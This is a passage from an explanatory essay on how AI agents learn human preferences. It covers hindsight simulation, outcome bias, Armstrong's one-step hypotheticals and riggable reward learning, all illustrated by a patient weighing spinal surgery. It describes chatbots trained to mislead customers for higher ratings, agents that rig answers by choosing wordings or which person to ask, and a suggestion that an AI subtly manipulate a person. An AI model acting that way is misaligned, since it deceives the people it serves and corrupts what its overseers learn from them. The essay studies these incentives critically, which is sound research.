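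This removes the reward for misleading the customer about the outcome, but the chatbot can still earn reward from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly gives unlabelled sets an 80 per cent chance of having 8K, buying one appears to be worth +30, and training will reward the chatbot for steering customers towards unlabelled sets, even if it describes them honestly.

A theorem in the paper deals with a separate question, which is how far ahead the simulation has to run. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits $\underline{r}$ and $\bar r$, that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If they see $N$ steps of the future, the difference in value they perceive between two courses of events is within

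$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

of the difference they would perceive if they saw everything. The error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but this can take a long time. If each step is a year, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and yearly rewards run from 0 to 1, a whole future can be worth up to 20. A simulation that runs ten years ahead can still be wrong by 11.4. That hardly matters for a television but would matter a lot for a numb leg.

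The theorem also assumes that the simulated events are correct. It does not bound the harm from an inaccurate simulator, or from a simulated customer who decides differently from a real one.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

In the version published at the 2026 ACL conference, Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each product, restaurant or course had eight features, each of which was present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were small Llama models from Meta, and a larger Llama model played the customers.

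The researchers trained chatbots with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO learns a reward model from the comparisons, then trains the chatbot on new answers it produces during training. DPO and SimPO train the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons. For Llama-2-7B in the shop, PPO with immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a normalised scale but a true utility of −0.71, which means that customers ended up worse off. With DPO, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51. Partial hindsight raised true utility to 0.18 with both methods, while ratings fell to 0.41 for PPO and 0.35 for DPO. SimPO with hindsight did about as well. Ratings exceeded utility most for PPO with immediate feedback, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps trying new answers finds more ways to please customers.

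Using the small chatbot's own model as the simulator lowered PPO's true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim about the AI's own world model, but only for an easy case, because the researchers had written down every product's features and simulating an outcome seems to have required little more than checking a list.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated their satisfaction again and chose whether to keep it.

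| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally at first, so a developer would not have been able to tell from their immediate ratings which one was misleading them. In a separate check, the language model playing the customer preferred the same shop as most of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time.

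This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice and that hindsight helps. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar risks, because the researchers told participants what to want. A buyer who needs 8K can judge a television without it, but the woman on the plane could learn that her leg would be numb and still not know how to judge that outcome.

Training on shopping also affected unrelated tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, accuracy was 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after training on immediate feedback and 58 per cent after training with hindsight. On TrustLLM, a broader test, the model refused 62 per cent of requests for private information before training, 58 per cent after immediate feedback and 71 per cent after hindsight. Liang and colleagues report the same pattern on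 TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Many of the differences are small, but nearly all favour hindsight.

Partial hindsight can leave a person unaware of a better option. In the researchers' example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. In the simulation, such a customer finds that the racks adjust as promised but never learns about the cheaper model. Oracle hindsight should fix this for dishwashers, but for surgery it would require simulating the life the woman would have had without the operation.

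### Two gambles with the same approval rate

One simulated outcome tells a customer most of what she needs to know about a product, because a product usually has a feature or lacks it, but one outcome of a risky choice can be very misleading. Suppose an adviser can recommend a gamble that wins 10 with a probability of 80 per cent and loses 20 otherwise. Its average payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. Another gamble has the same odds and the same loss but wins only 1, so its average payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2. If each rater sees one simulated outcome and answers yes or no when asked whether the advice was good, raters who see a win will say yes and those who see a loss will say no, so both gambles will get 80 per cent approval.

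The problem gets worse if the adviser can also recommend a gamble that wins 1 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise loses 20. This gamble loses 1.1 on average but gets 90 per cent approval, so training would favour it over the gamble that gains 4. An adviser trained this way would learn to recommend gambles that win often, regardless of the size of their losses. It would also learn to advise against travel insurance, since most trips go well and most travellers would afterwards consider the premium wasted.

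Comparing two outcomes, as the simulated customers did with two shops, only partly solves the problem. About 82 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, raters who see one outcome of each of the first two gambles will prefer the one that can win 10. But if they compare the gamble that loses 3.2 on average with doing nothing, they will still prefer the gamble 80 per cent of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) explains that when a hidden factor affects people's answers, a model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often they beat the alternatives. Here the hidden factor is which outcome each rater saw. Doing nothing wins 20 per cent of its comparisons and the losing gamble wins 49 per cent, so the model ranks the losing gamble above doing nothing.

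### Judging a choice by its result

People find it hard to ignore a gamble's outcome and judge only whether the gamble was sensible given its odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 40 people to rate the thinking behind another person's choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. The participants knew the odds and that a fair roulette wheel would decide the result. They rated his thinking 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

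The effect is probably stronger when people see only one outcome, as raters of AI advice would. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 people about a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Half read that the operation had succeeded and half that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the few who believed that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success, so telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough.

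It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome may be evidence that the decision-maker ignored a known danger. But when a simulator draws the outcome at known odds, a loss is bad luck and isn't evidence of such a mistake.

Outcome bias does less damage if raters give numbers and the learner averages them. When the man took the gamble, participants' ratings of him, weighted by the odds, averaged 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7. When he took the $200 instead, they gave him 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost, for a weighted average of 10.5. They rated the safe choice higher overall, although it pays $40 less on average. A learner with only one rating of each choice could easily have missed this.

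Those figures also show a drawback of oracle hindsight. The man received $200 either way, but people rated his choice nearly six points lower when they knew he would have won $300. Showing raters what they missed makes it harder for an adviser to hide a better option, but it also lets regret affect their ratings.

### Showing ten outcomes at once

Showing each rater several outcomes makes them less likely to approve a bad gamble because of a lucky result. The table is based on the assumption that raters approve a gamble when the outcomes they see add up to a gain.

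| Gamble | Average payoff | Approval after one outcome | Approval after ten random outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 (80%) or lose 20 (20%) | +4.0 | 80% | 88% |
| Win 1 (80%) or lose 20 (20%) | −3.2 | 80% | 11% |
| Win 1 (90%) or lose 20 (10%) | −1.1 | 90% | 35% |

Showing each rater ten outcomes is enough to rank the best gamble first, but the third gamble still gets 35 per cent approval because a third of raters never see it lose. As with simulated investment returns, matching the sample to the stated odds is safer. For a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of winning 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, a hundred outcomes with exactly one loss would show every rater that the total is negative.

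But adding up outcomes suits a risk that someone takes many times, and the woman will have at most one operation. An agent that shows her ten patients, two of them with numb legs, should make clear that she will be only one of the ten.

### Asking how much better

Raters can also report how good or bad an outcome was. If they score the first gamble +10 after a win and −20 after a loss, its average score is +4, and the second gamble's is −3.2. With enough raters, this works even if each one sees only one outcome.

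In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method limited to "A is better than B" answers can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. To measure the size of improvements, they asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The raters reported that each judgement took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple choice.

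A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on simple choices. That is encouraging but not surprising, because the second model's training data contained no amounts. The raters also paid nothing, so their answers were hypothetical. People may also overprice long shots, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. Asking raters to price an outcome that has already happened should help, because there are no odds to neglect. But if an agent asks the woman to price the operation itself, she could make the same error.

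Numerical scores are not always more informative than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) randomly assigned people to make comparisons or give scores in several tasks. Scoring typically took much longer, and converting the scores to rankings did not always produce fewer errors than asking for comparisons directly. Scores are worth the extra effort mainly when the stakes differ a lot, such as between a wasted evening and a numb leg.

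### What the simulation leaves out

Averaging people's scores for outcomes assumes expected utility, so it leaves out their attitude to risk. A woman who hates gambling with her health may still give a successful operation the top score afterwards, because by then the risk is over. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that users differ in risk tolerance and leave tailoring the simulated outcomes to each person for future work.

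The agent can get round this by asking two kinds of question. It could first ask the woman to rate her present life, life without pain and life with a numb leg. Suppose she gives them 70, 95 and 30. The operation is then worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82, which is more than 70, so expected utility favours it and an agent with only her ratings would book it. The agent should then state the odds and ask whether she would accept. If she says no, she may have misunderstood the odds or she may mind the risk itself, and the agent can ask her which.

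Her rating of 30 is still a guess. The simulation can show her that the leg is numb, that she walks unaided and that she no longer drives, but she has to imagine how she would feel about it. If she doesn't foresee how much she would adapt, she will rate the outcome too low, just as she would have before seeing the simulation. A longer simulation could include her mood five years later, but then the program would supply the judgement that the agent wanted from her.

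Errors in the simulator are harder to notice. If it produces a numb leg in 5 per cent of cases instead of 20, the same ratings make the operation worth about 92. For a woman who rated her present life at 85, that would change the decision from no to yes. Her answers would not reveal the mistake, because she rated each outcome honestly. Using the same AI model for advice and simulation adds to the danger. If the model wrongly predicts that numbness usually wears off, it will give bad advice and then show her a future in which the advice worked. The agent should therefore take the odds from the surgeon and store them separately from her ratings. If the surgeon revises the 20 per cent, the agent can then redo the calculation without asking her to imagine the numb leg again.

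## Armstrong's short hypothetical questions and the problem of steering the answer

A simulation vivid enough to show the woman life with a numb leg may also change what she wants. If she then accepts the operation, the agent can't easily tell whether she already held that view or the simulation produced it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to influence the person as little as possible. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he suggests using people's reactions to single brief prompts. An AI would have to predict most of these reactions because it could never try every prompt.

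### Judgements a person could make but hasn't

People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about his politics or his taste in music, though he could talk about either if a friend asked. Armstrong wants an AI to also take account of the preferences people aren't thinking about.

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a person's judgement that one situation is better than another, made within their own mental model of the two. The model includes only a few features of the world, and the judgement does not address the others. *Simple and composite partial preferences* lists examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched".

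In one of Armstrong's examples, a woman is thinking about her friends. In situation $S_1$, X is sleeping with Y, but A wrongly believes that Y is sleeping with Z. Situation $S_2$ is the same except that A knows the truth. Her mental model, $M$, has variables for who is sleeping with whom and for what A believes. If she values honesty, she judges $S_1$ to be worse, which Armstrong writes as a negative number, say $J(S_1,S_2)=-2$. The sign shows which situation she prefers, and the size shows how strongly. Swapping the two situations reverses the sign.

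She might never have made this judgement if nobody had raised the subject. Armstrong therefore imagines all the short interventions that could prompt someone to judge something, such as a friend's question, an email or a television in the background. Each possible intervention $h$ around time $t$ leads to a model and a judgement:

$$f_t(h)=(M,J)$$

If a friend asks her "Should somebody tell A?", she pictures A being deceived and arrives at −2. If the friend asks "Is it any of our business?", she may picture a breach of privacy and judge that A is better off not knowing. Both judgements belong to the map $f_t$, even if no friend asks either question.

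Nobody could test a person on every possible intervention, so the AI has to estimate how she would judge each one from what it knows about her. Her judgement counts even if she only thinks it and never says it. This is a very pure form of counterfactual elicitation, and it needs a good model of the person. When GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices between fictional lives, knowing a person's background and attitudes hardly improved its predictions, so it fell well short of having such a model.

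Armstrong calls everyday questions "zero-step" hypotheticals. A one-step hypothetical is about something the person has not considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He describes this as the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. But he asks only how someone would first react to a new problem, without assuming she has become any wiser.

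The woman on the plane has never thought about giving up driving, so a remark about a colleague who had to stop driving would be a one-step hypothetical for her. The operation fits the method less well. Armstrong distinguishes simple partial preferences, which take one model and one comparison, from composite ones, which take a chain of reasoning through several models. His example is whether to sacrifice a life to save a relic. Someone may decide at once that no object is worth a life, or may go back and forth between considering the relic's worshippers and considering the victim. A question about spinal surgery would probably start a long chain of reasoning about pain, work, driving and fear. An agent using his method would do better to estimate her reactions to each of these and combine them itself.

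### Why the question has to be short and come first

Armstrong requires each hypothetical question to be short and to be the first the person is asked in a given period, which might be a week. Both rules limit how far the AI can change the person's values when it is supposed to be recording them. A long description can persuade the person, and someone asked a second question has already thought about the first.

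Under the second rule, the agent has to work out what the woman would think if it mentioned her leg first, and what she would think if it mentioned relief first. Only one can come first, so the agent can't observe both responses in one week and has to estimate at least one of them.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong imagines asking someone what he would pay for a small violin. His answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they also change if the question accurately calls the violin "handmade". An agent could average all the prices, give more weight to the evening ones because there are fewer of them, or decide that one time of day represents the man best. It would also have to decide whether he cares about handmade things or merely likes the word.

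A real agent could ask only one or perhaps two questions before the man's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong suggests that if the agent has seen the man value other objects more highly in the evening, it can use that pattern to adjust a single evening price for the violin. The woman's agent could do something similar if it knew that she turns down most proposals when she is tired. But it would need many examples, and it would have to assume that she treats an operation the way she treats other proposals.

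A commenter on the violin example asks whether the later answers are really the tainted ones, since people usually think their opinions improve with reflection. If the woman first refuses the operation and then remembers that her sister can look after her, her second answer is plainly better. But if she changes her mind because the agent has spent an hour describing happy former patients, her first answer may be closer to her own view. Using her first answer protects her from the agent's influence but ignores anything she would have worked out for herself.

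Armstrong concedes that the answers will contradict each other. A question can bring to mind different mental models, or different judgements within the same model, depending on how it is phrased, when it is asked and who asks it. He expects one-step hypotheticals to produce more contradictions than everyday questions. When a reader asked whether these hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer, he replied that they do a bit of both. But he doesn't expect the answers to be random, and he thinks the pattern of which prompts produce which answers is informative.

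That is plausible, and it fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's data, in which preferences reversed between bids and choices mostly in one direction. But knowing the pattern doesn't settle which answer an agent should follow. The agent could predict perfectly that the woman accepts when it mentions relief and refuses when it mentions her leg, and still not know whether to book the operation.

### Sorting red cubes and blue eggs

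Armstrong's 2019 research agenda tries to settle such contradictions. The AI would collect someone's partial preferences, weight each by its strength, group similar ones, extend them to cases she hasn't considered, and combine them into a single utility function. Armstrong admits that human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he chose one because it is more stable than other kinds of goal when an AI modifies itself, and easier to move from one system to another.

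Armstrong's first attempt added the preferences up, and *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* shows why that fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all equally strongly. If each win adds half a point and each loss subtracts half a point, A and B both score 1, even though she prefers A to B. One more win would put B ahead. Adding preferences up therefore favors options that appear in many comparisons, which would be a serious fault in an agent that decides which questions to ask.

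Armstrong's replacement looks for the utilities that come closest to the differences the person reported. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies it to a robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) into bins. The robot's preferences about a rube include these three:

- The rube bin is better than the blegg bin, with a weight of 20.
- The rube bin is better than the floor, with a weight of 12.
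- The floor is better than the blegg bin, with a weight of 12.

These don't fit together, because two steps of 12 make 24 and the robot puts the whole distance at 20. Let a rube on the floor be worth 0, a rube in its own bin $x$, and a rube in the wrong bin $-x$. Armstrong's rule squares the gap between each reported difference and the fitted one, multiplies it by the preference's weight, and minimises the total:

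$$20(20-2x)^2+12(12-x)^2+12(12-x)^2$$

The minimum is at $x\approx 10.46$, which puts the two bins about 20.9 apart. This distance is closer to 20 than to 24 because the preference with a weight of 20 has more influence on the result. The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60 for them.

Each weight sets both the size of the difference and how much priority the formula gives to matching it. Armstrong says that the two usually go together in people, but not always. The woman may be certain that she slightly prefers a morning appointment, but very unsure about a numb leg that matters enormously to her. The formula would give priority to matching her view of the leg, where her answers are least reliable.

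### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, it raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it concerns. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a top-down process in which the AI combines the highest-level preferences first and uses the result to adjust the level below.

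One of the robot's two meta-preferences, with a weight of 1, is to treat rubes and bleggs alike. This lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1, so the recalculated values are about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. They would be equal if the meta-preference had a weight of 1.5. A weak wish to be fair therefore narrows the gap without closing it, which seems right for people too. If the woman mildly wishes that her fear of hospitals counted for less, an agent should give the fear a little less weight rather than ignore it.

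The second meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. It removes the robot's two minor preferences about its conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1. Armstrong writes that the robot itself finds the values those preferences produce ugly and unjustified, so removing them seems useful at first.

Later in the same example, strange objects begin to arrive on the belt. Some are alive and some float or glow, and the robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about the bins, it has no reason to press the button, because it can ignore the objects. If it still has its conveyor-belt preferences, it loses 4.44 points whenever a rube leaves the room and 2 whenever a blegg does, and it can't be sure that a glowing object isn't partly a rube. A cautious robot might then give up as much as about 3.2 points to avoid an object that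 seemed half rube and half blegg. Tidying the robot's preferences therefore removed its only reason for caution in an unfamiliar situation. People could lose something in the same way, since a preference that looks pointless in ordinary life may matter only when a new kind of risk appears.

The agenda also deals with mistakes. If someone wants to date a man because they think he would make them happy and respected, the AI should keep their wishes for happiness and respect, but steer them away from him if they are wrong about him. Armstrong also counts a preference as factually mistaken if it rests on long-term feelings the person wouldn't have. The woman's dread of a numb leg would partly count as mistaken if she has failed to foresee how far she would adapt. He would keep a preference that is merely nasty, because the aim is to represent the person, not improve them.

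In extreme or unfamiliar situations, Armstrong would give people's answers less weight, even if they felt certain, and would count ambiguity itself as slightly bad. Like Buchak's principle, this cautious default doesn't account for the gains missed through caution.

### Objections about unfamiliar cases and true preferences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, objected to the claim that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to every possible case. He used his own preference for the existence of positive conscious experiences as an example. To apply it everywhere, he would have to know which physical systems have such experiences, and he had no idea how to tell. He thought that people handle such questions by doing philosophy, so someone might need to work out what that involves and teach an AI to do it.

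Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. He replied that the problem belongs to an earlier stage of the agenda, where the AI connects a person's concepts to things in the world. His plan for that stage relies on what else the person associates with a concept. For example, people who want "natural" food often assume that natural means healthy, traditional and unpolluting, and those ideas are easier to apply to a new product.

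The reply moves the difficulty without solving it, because the answer still depends on the associations of whoever gives it. When a purple object with twenty flat faces arrives, the robot can't classify it by colour, so it goes by the sharp edges and treats the object as closer to a rube. A robot with other associations could have called it a blegg. Similarly, the woman may associate a numb leg with a wheelchair, which would mislead the agent just where it most needs her associations. Armstrong later made this problem central to his work. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes growing capability as a change in an AI's model of the world and warns that goals defined in terms of the old model will go badly wrong.

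Other readers doubted that people have preferences to find. One pointed out that he might prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which breaks the rule that swapping two options reverses the sign of the preference. Armstrong answered that such a preference is conditional, as when someone wants whichever fruit she didn't have yesterday. The reader agreed that this handles many cases, but still thought that nothing in the mind is a preference and that people use the word for a pattern in what someone does.

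Another reader argued that once designers have chosen a way to model people and a method of learning from them, there is no further "actual preference" for the AI to check its result against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he writes of synthesising a utility function instead of discovering one. He suggested telling the public that people have no consistent preferences, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

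This is a drawback, because nobody can fully test the validity of a method that partly defines what it measures. Armstrong argues that a rough approximation would still avoid disasters. For example, human contact is sometimes painful, but a capable AI should recognise, as anyone can, that most people would hate total isolation, so it wouldn't end all contact to spare them pain. The argument is reasonable for outcomes that nearly everyone would recognise as terrible. It helps much less with the operation, since informed people who know the woman well could disagree about which choice would be the failure.

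### Which parent to ask

Armstrong expects that if an AI presents someone with a synthesised utility function and tells her "this is what you really prefer", she will almost inevitably say no, partly because a machine has told her. He suggests involving her in building the function, and wonders whether the AI should subtly manipulate her into accepting it if the function is safe enough. A reader replied that anyone who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the AI less.

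*Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions that an AI can influence people's preferences through how it presents an issue. If it also earns reward for satisfying those preferences, it has an incentive to encourage ones that are easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learner has this incentive, using the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor.

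The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which reward function the child will have. Success is easier for a banker, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants to maximise reward will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the learner's actions change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

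Learning is uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is everything the learner has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a way the world might be. The learner's experience changes how likely each $\mu$ is, but not how likely each $R$ is given $\mu$. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree on a career and the child doesn't know which one, because asking either parent reveals a fact that was settled beforehand.

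A case between these two looks safe but still lets the child influence the answer. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. Asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't change the odds and the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how much an agent can exploit this. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, but the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

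The woman's agent could face the riggable version of this problem. Suppose it earns reward for doing what she says she wants, and accepting the slot is quicker and easier than arranging years of pain treatment. Suppose also that she would say yes to a question about relief but no to a question about her leg. Choosing between the two wordings is then like choosing whether to ask the mother or the father. The agent will ask about relief because a yes is easier to act on, and it can do so without telling her anything false.

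### Losing for certain

An agent may accept a sure loss in order to rig the answer. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker reward function, while asking the father gives 1 under the doctor reward function. Under either function alone, asking the father would score one point more, but the child gives up that point to be scored by the more generous function.

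Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some alternative is sure to do better under every reward function the learning process could produce. An agent that maximises expected reward never does this if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the best policy does it under at least one relabelling, which swaps or rescales the reward functions and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every riggable agent will sacrifice reward, but a designer can't rule it out without checking the particular rewards.

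### The answer it would have got

Their remedy changes which answer counts. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself, so the process is highly riggable. If the agent is told instead to maximise the reward someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

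To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$, which is a fixed way of behaving. For each way the world might be, the agent works out what it would have learned by following the default:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The result is uninfluenceable because the formula includes none of the agent's actual actions. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct career is whatever the mother would say. The agent can still learn the answer by asking her, but it gains nothing by asking the father instead.

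Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south representing two careers. Each move reduces its reward by 0.1. The standard agent takes its reward function from the first parent it asks, and splits its reward evenly between the two careers if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give. In the table, both agents' rewards are calculated from the mother's answer.

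| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
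| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. The second row is more worrying, because the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both so that it can keep counting the money at half value. By its own reckoning, it earns 4.9. If an agent like this acted for the woman, it would have a reason not to ask about the operation when it expected an inconvenient answer.

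The counterfactual agent does so well partly because the default also defines the correct answer. The choice of which parent to ask by default is mathematically arbitrary. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent in the third row would have asked the right person and scored 5.2. In the first row, the right career would have been doctor, and the same trip to the mother and the money would have scored −0.5.

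For the operation, the default might be the surgeon's usual consultation or a conversation with a patients' support group. If the surgeon tends to recommend surgery, using the consultation would from the start bias the agent's estimate of what the woman wants, though the agent couldn't add to that bias through its choice of words. The agent would also have to predict a conversation that never took place, with the usual prediction errors. A sensible default would probably be one she chose herself before the flight, such as what she would say after talking to her own doctor with nobody pressing her.

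The remedy can also make the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But the woman will want to correct her agent when she lands. If the agent can't change its target, she may not be able to either, unless the designers planned for her to change her mind.

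### Interfaces that shape the answer

Some researchers influence people's answers on purpose. A learner has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices, and if people follow a different rule, it infers the wrong reward function. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to make people follow the rule that the learner already assumes.

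The clips show a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose two clips start five moves from the goal and last three moves each. In the first, the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects a coin, for a total of −3 + 1 = −2. In the second, it drives towards the goal and totals −3. Someone who adds up the points in each clip, a rule called partial return, prefers the first. Someone who compares each clip with the best possible play, a rule called regret, prefers the second, because the first leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal and lowers the best total it can still reach by five points.

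A third rule, change in expected return, matters when luck is involved. In one version of the game, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which loses the driver 50 points and ends the game. A driver who enters a tunnel when the odds are bad and comes out beside the goal has made a poor decision with a good result. His choice scores badly under the regret rule but well under change in expected return, which includes the value of where he ended up. Raters who let outcomes affect how they judge a decision, as Baron and Hershey's participants did, are mixing the quality of the decision with its result.

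Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's choices into line with a chosen rule. Showing people the relevant totals as they compared clips worked well, but it is only a proof of concept because it requires already knowing the reward function. Training people beforehand also brought their choices close to the chosen rule. Rewording the question had clear effects only for particular rules in particular settings. In a follow-up that tested the training on a new task, it failed to make people follow one rule, possibly because the procedure had tired them out.

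The researchers say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is believable for the game, whose points are fixed, but harder to apply to the woman, who may have no settled view of a numb leg before somebody asks. If she forms her preference while answering, changing the question can change her preference as well as how she expresses it.

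Some influence would still help her. If she judges other patients' decisions and condemns every one that ended badly, the agent can ask her to consider only what the patient knew beforehand. She would probably welcome this correction, which doesn't favour surgery over doing nothing. The same is true of a diagram that helps her understand the surgeon's 20 per cent.

Training her to fit the learner's assumptions could do damage, even with good intentions. Her own ratings might favour an operation that she refuses because she dislikes gambling with her health. An agent that assumes expected utility could teach her to multiply ratings by probabilities until her answers agreed with its formula. Its data would become more consistent, but it would lose the evidence that the formula left out something she cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't study risk aversion, but they suggest that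 their methods might extend to rules that include it. Training her to use such a rule would be safer, provided that the agent first found out which rule she wanted to follow.

The influence becomes manipulation when the agent picks a wording because of the answer it will produce, or relies on her not noticing. A question about relief may be fair if the designers chose it in advance for every patient and paired it with one about the leg, but it rigs her answer if the agent chose it after predicting that she would say yes. The designers can make this harder by fixing the wording before the agent estimates her reply and by letting her see the alternatives. They should also give the agent no reward for getting one answer over the other.

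## What a fully informed version of the person would choose

An agent that has ruled out manipulation still has to decide what to tell the woman, and which of her views to act on if what she hears changes her mind. One standard, from a tradition in moral philosophy, is that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she had all the relevant facts.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of the appeal of these theories. If something could be good for a person without any connection to what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. Loeb thinks that appealing to a general desire for whatever is good for us doesn't help, because that desire would be just as mysterious. Requiring full information allows the theory to account for mistakes, such as that of a man who drinks a glass of petrol because he thinks it is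 gin, and so wants the wrong thing by his own standards.

### Wanting something, and wanting it for yourself as you are

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a practical version of the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. The person could use only the facts available at the time, and no one could influence the result with prestige, rewards or loaded language. If the woman's dread of a numb leg would fade once she had thought clearly and often about how people live with one, the dread is not rational in Brandt's sense.

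In 1986, Peter Railton changed the question slightly, asking what a fully informed version of the person, looking at her actual situation, would want her to want. His question and Brandt's have different answers if the woman is considering a second opinion. Once she knew all the facts, she would already know what another surgeon thought, so she wouldn't want to pay for the consultation. On a literal reading of Brandt's test, the consultation therefore has no value. Railton's informed self doesn't need the consultation either, but she can see that the actual woman does, and wants her to book it.

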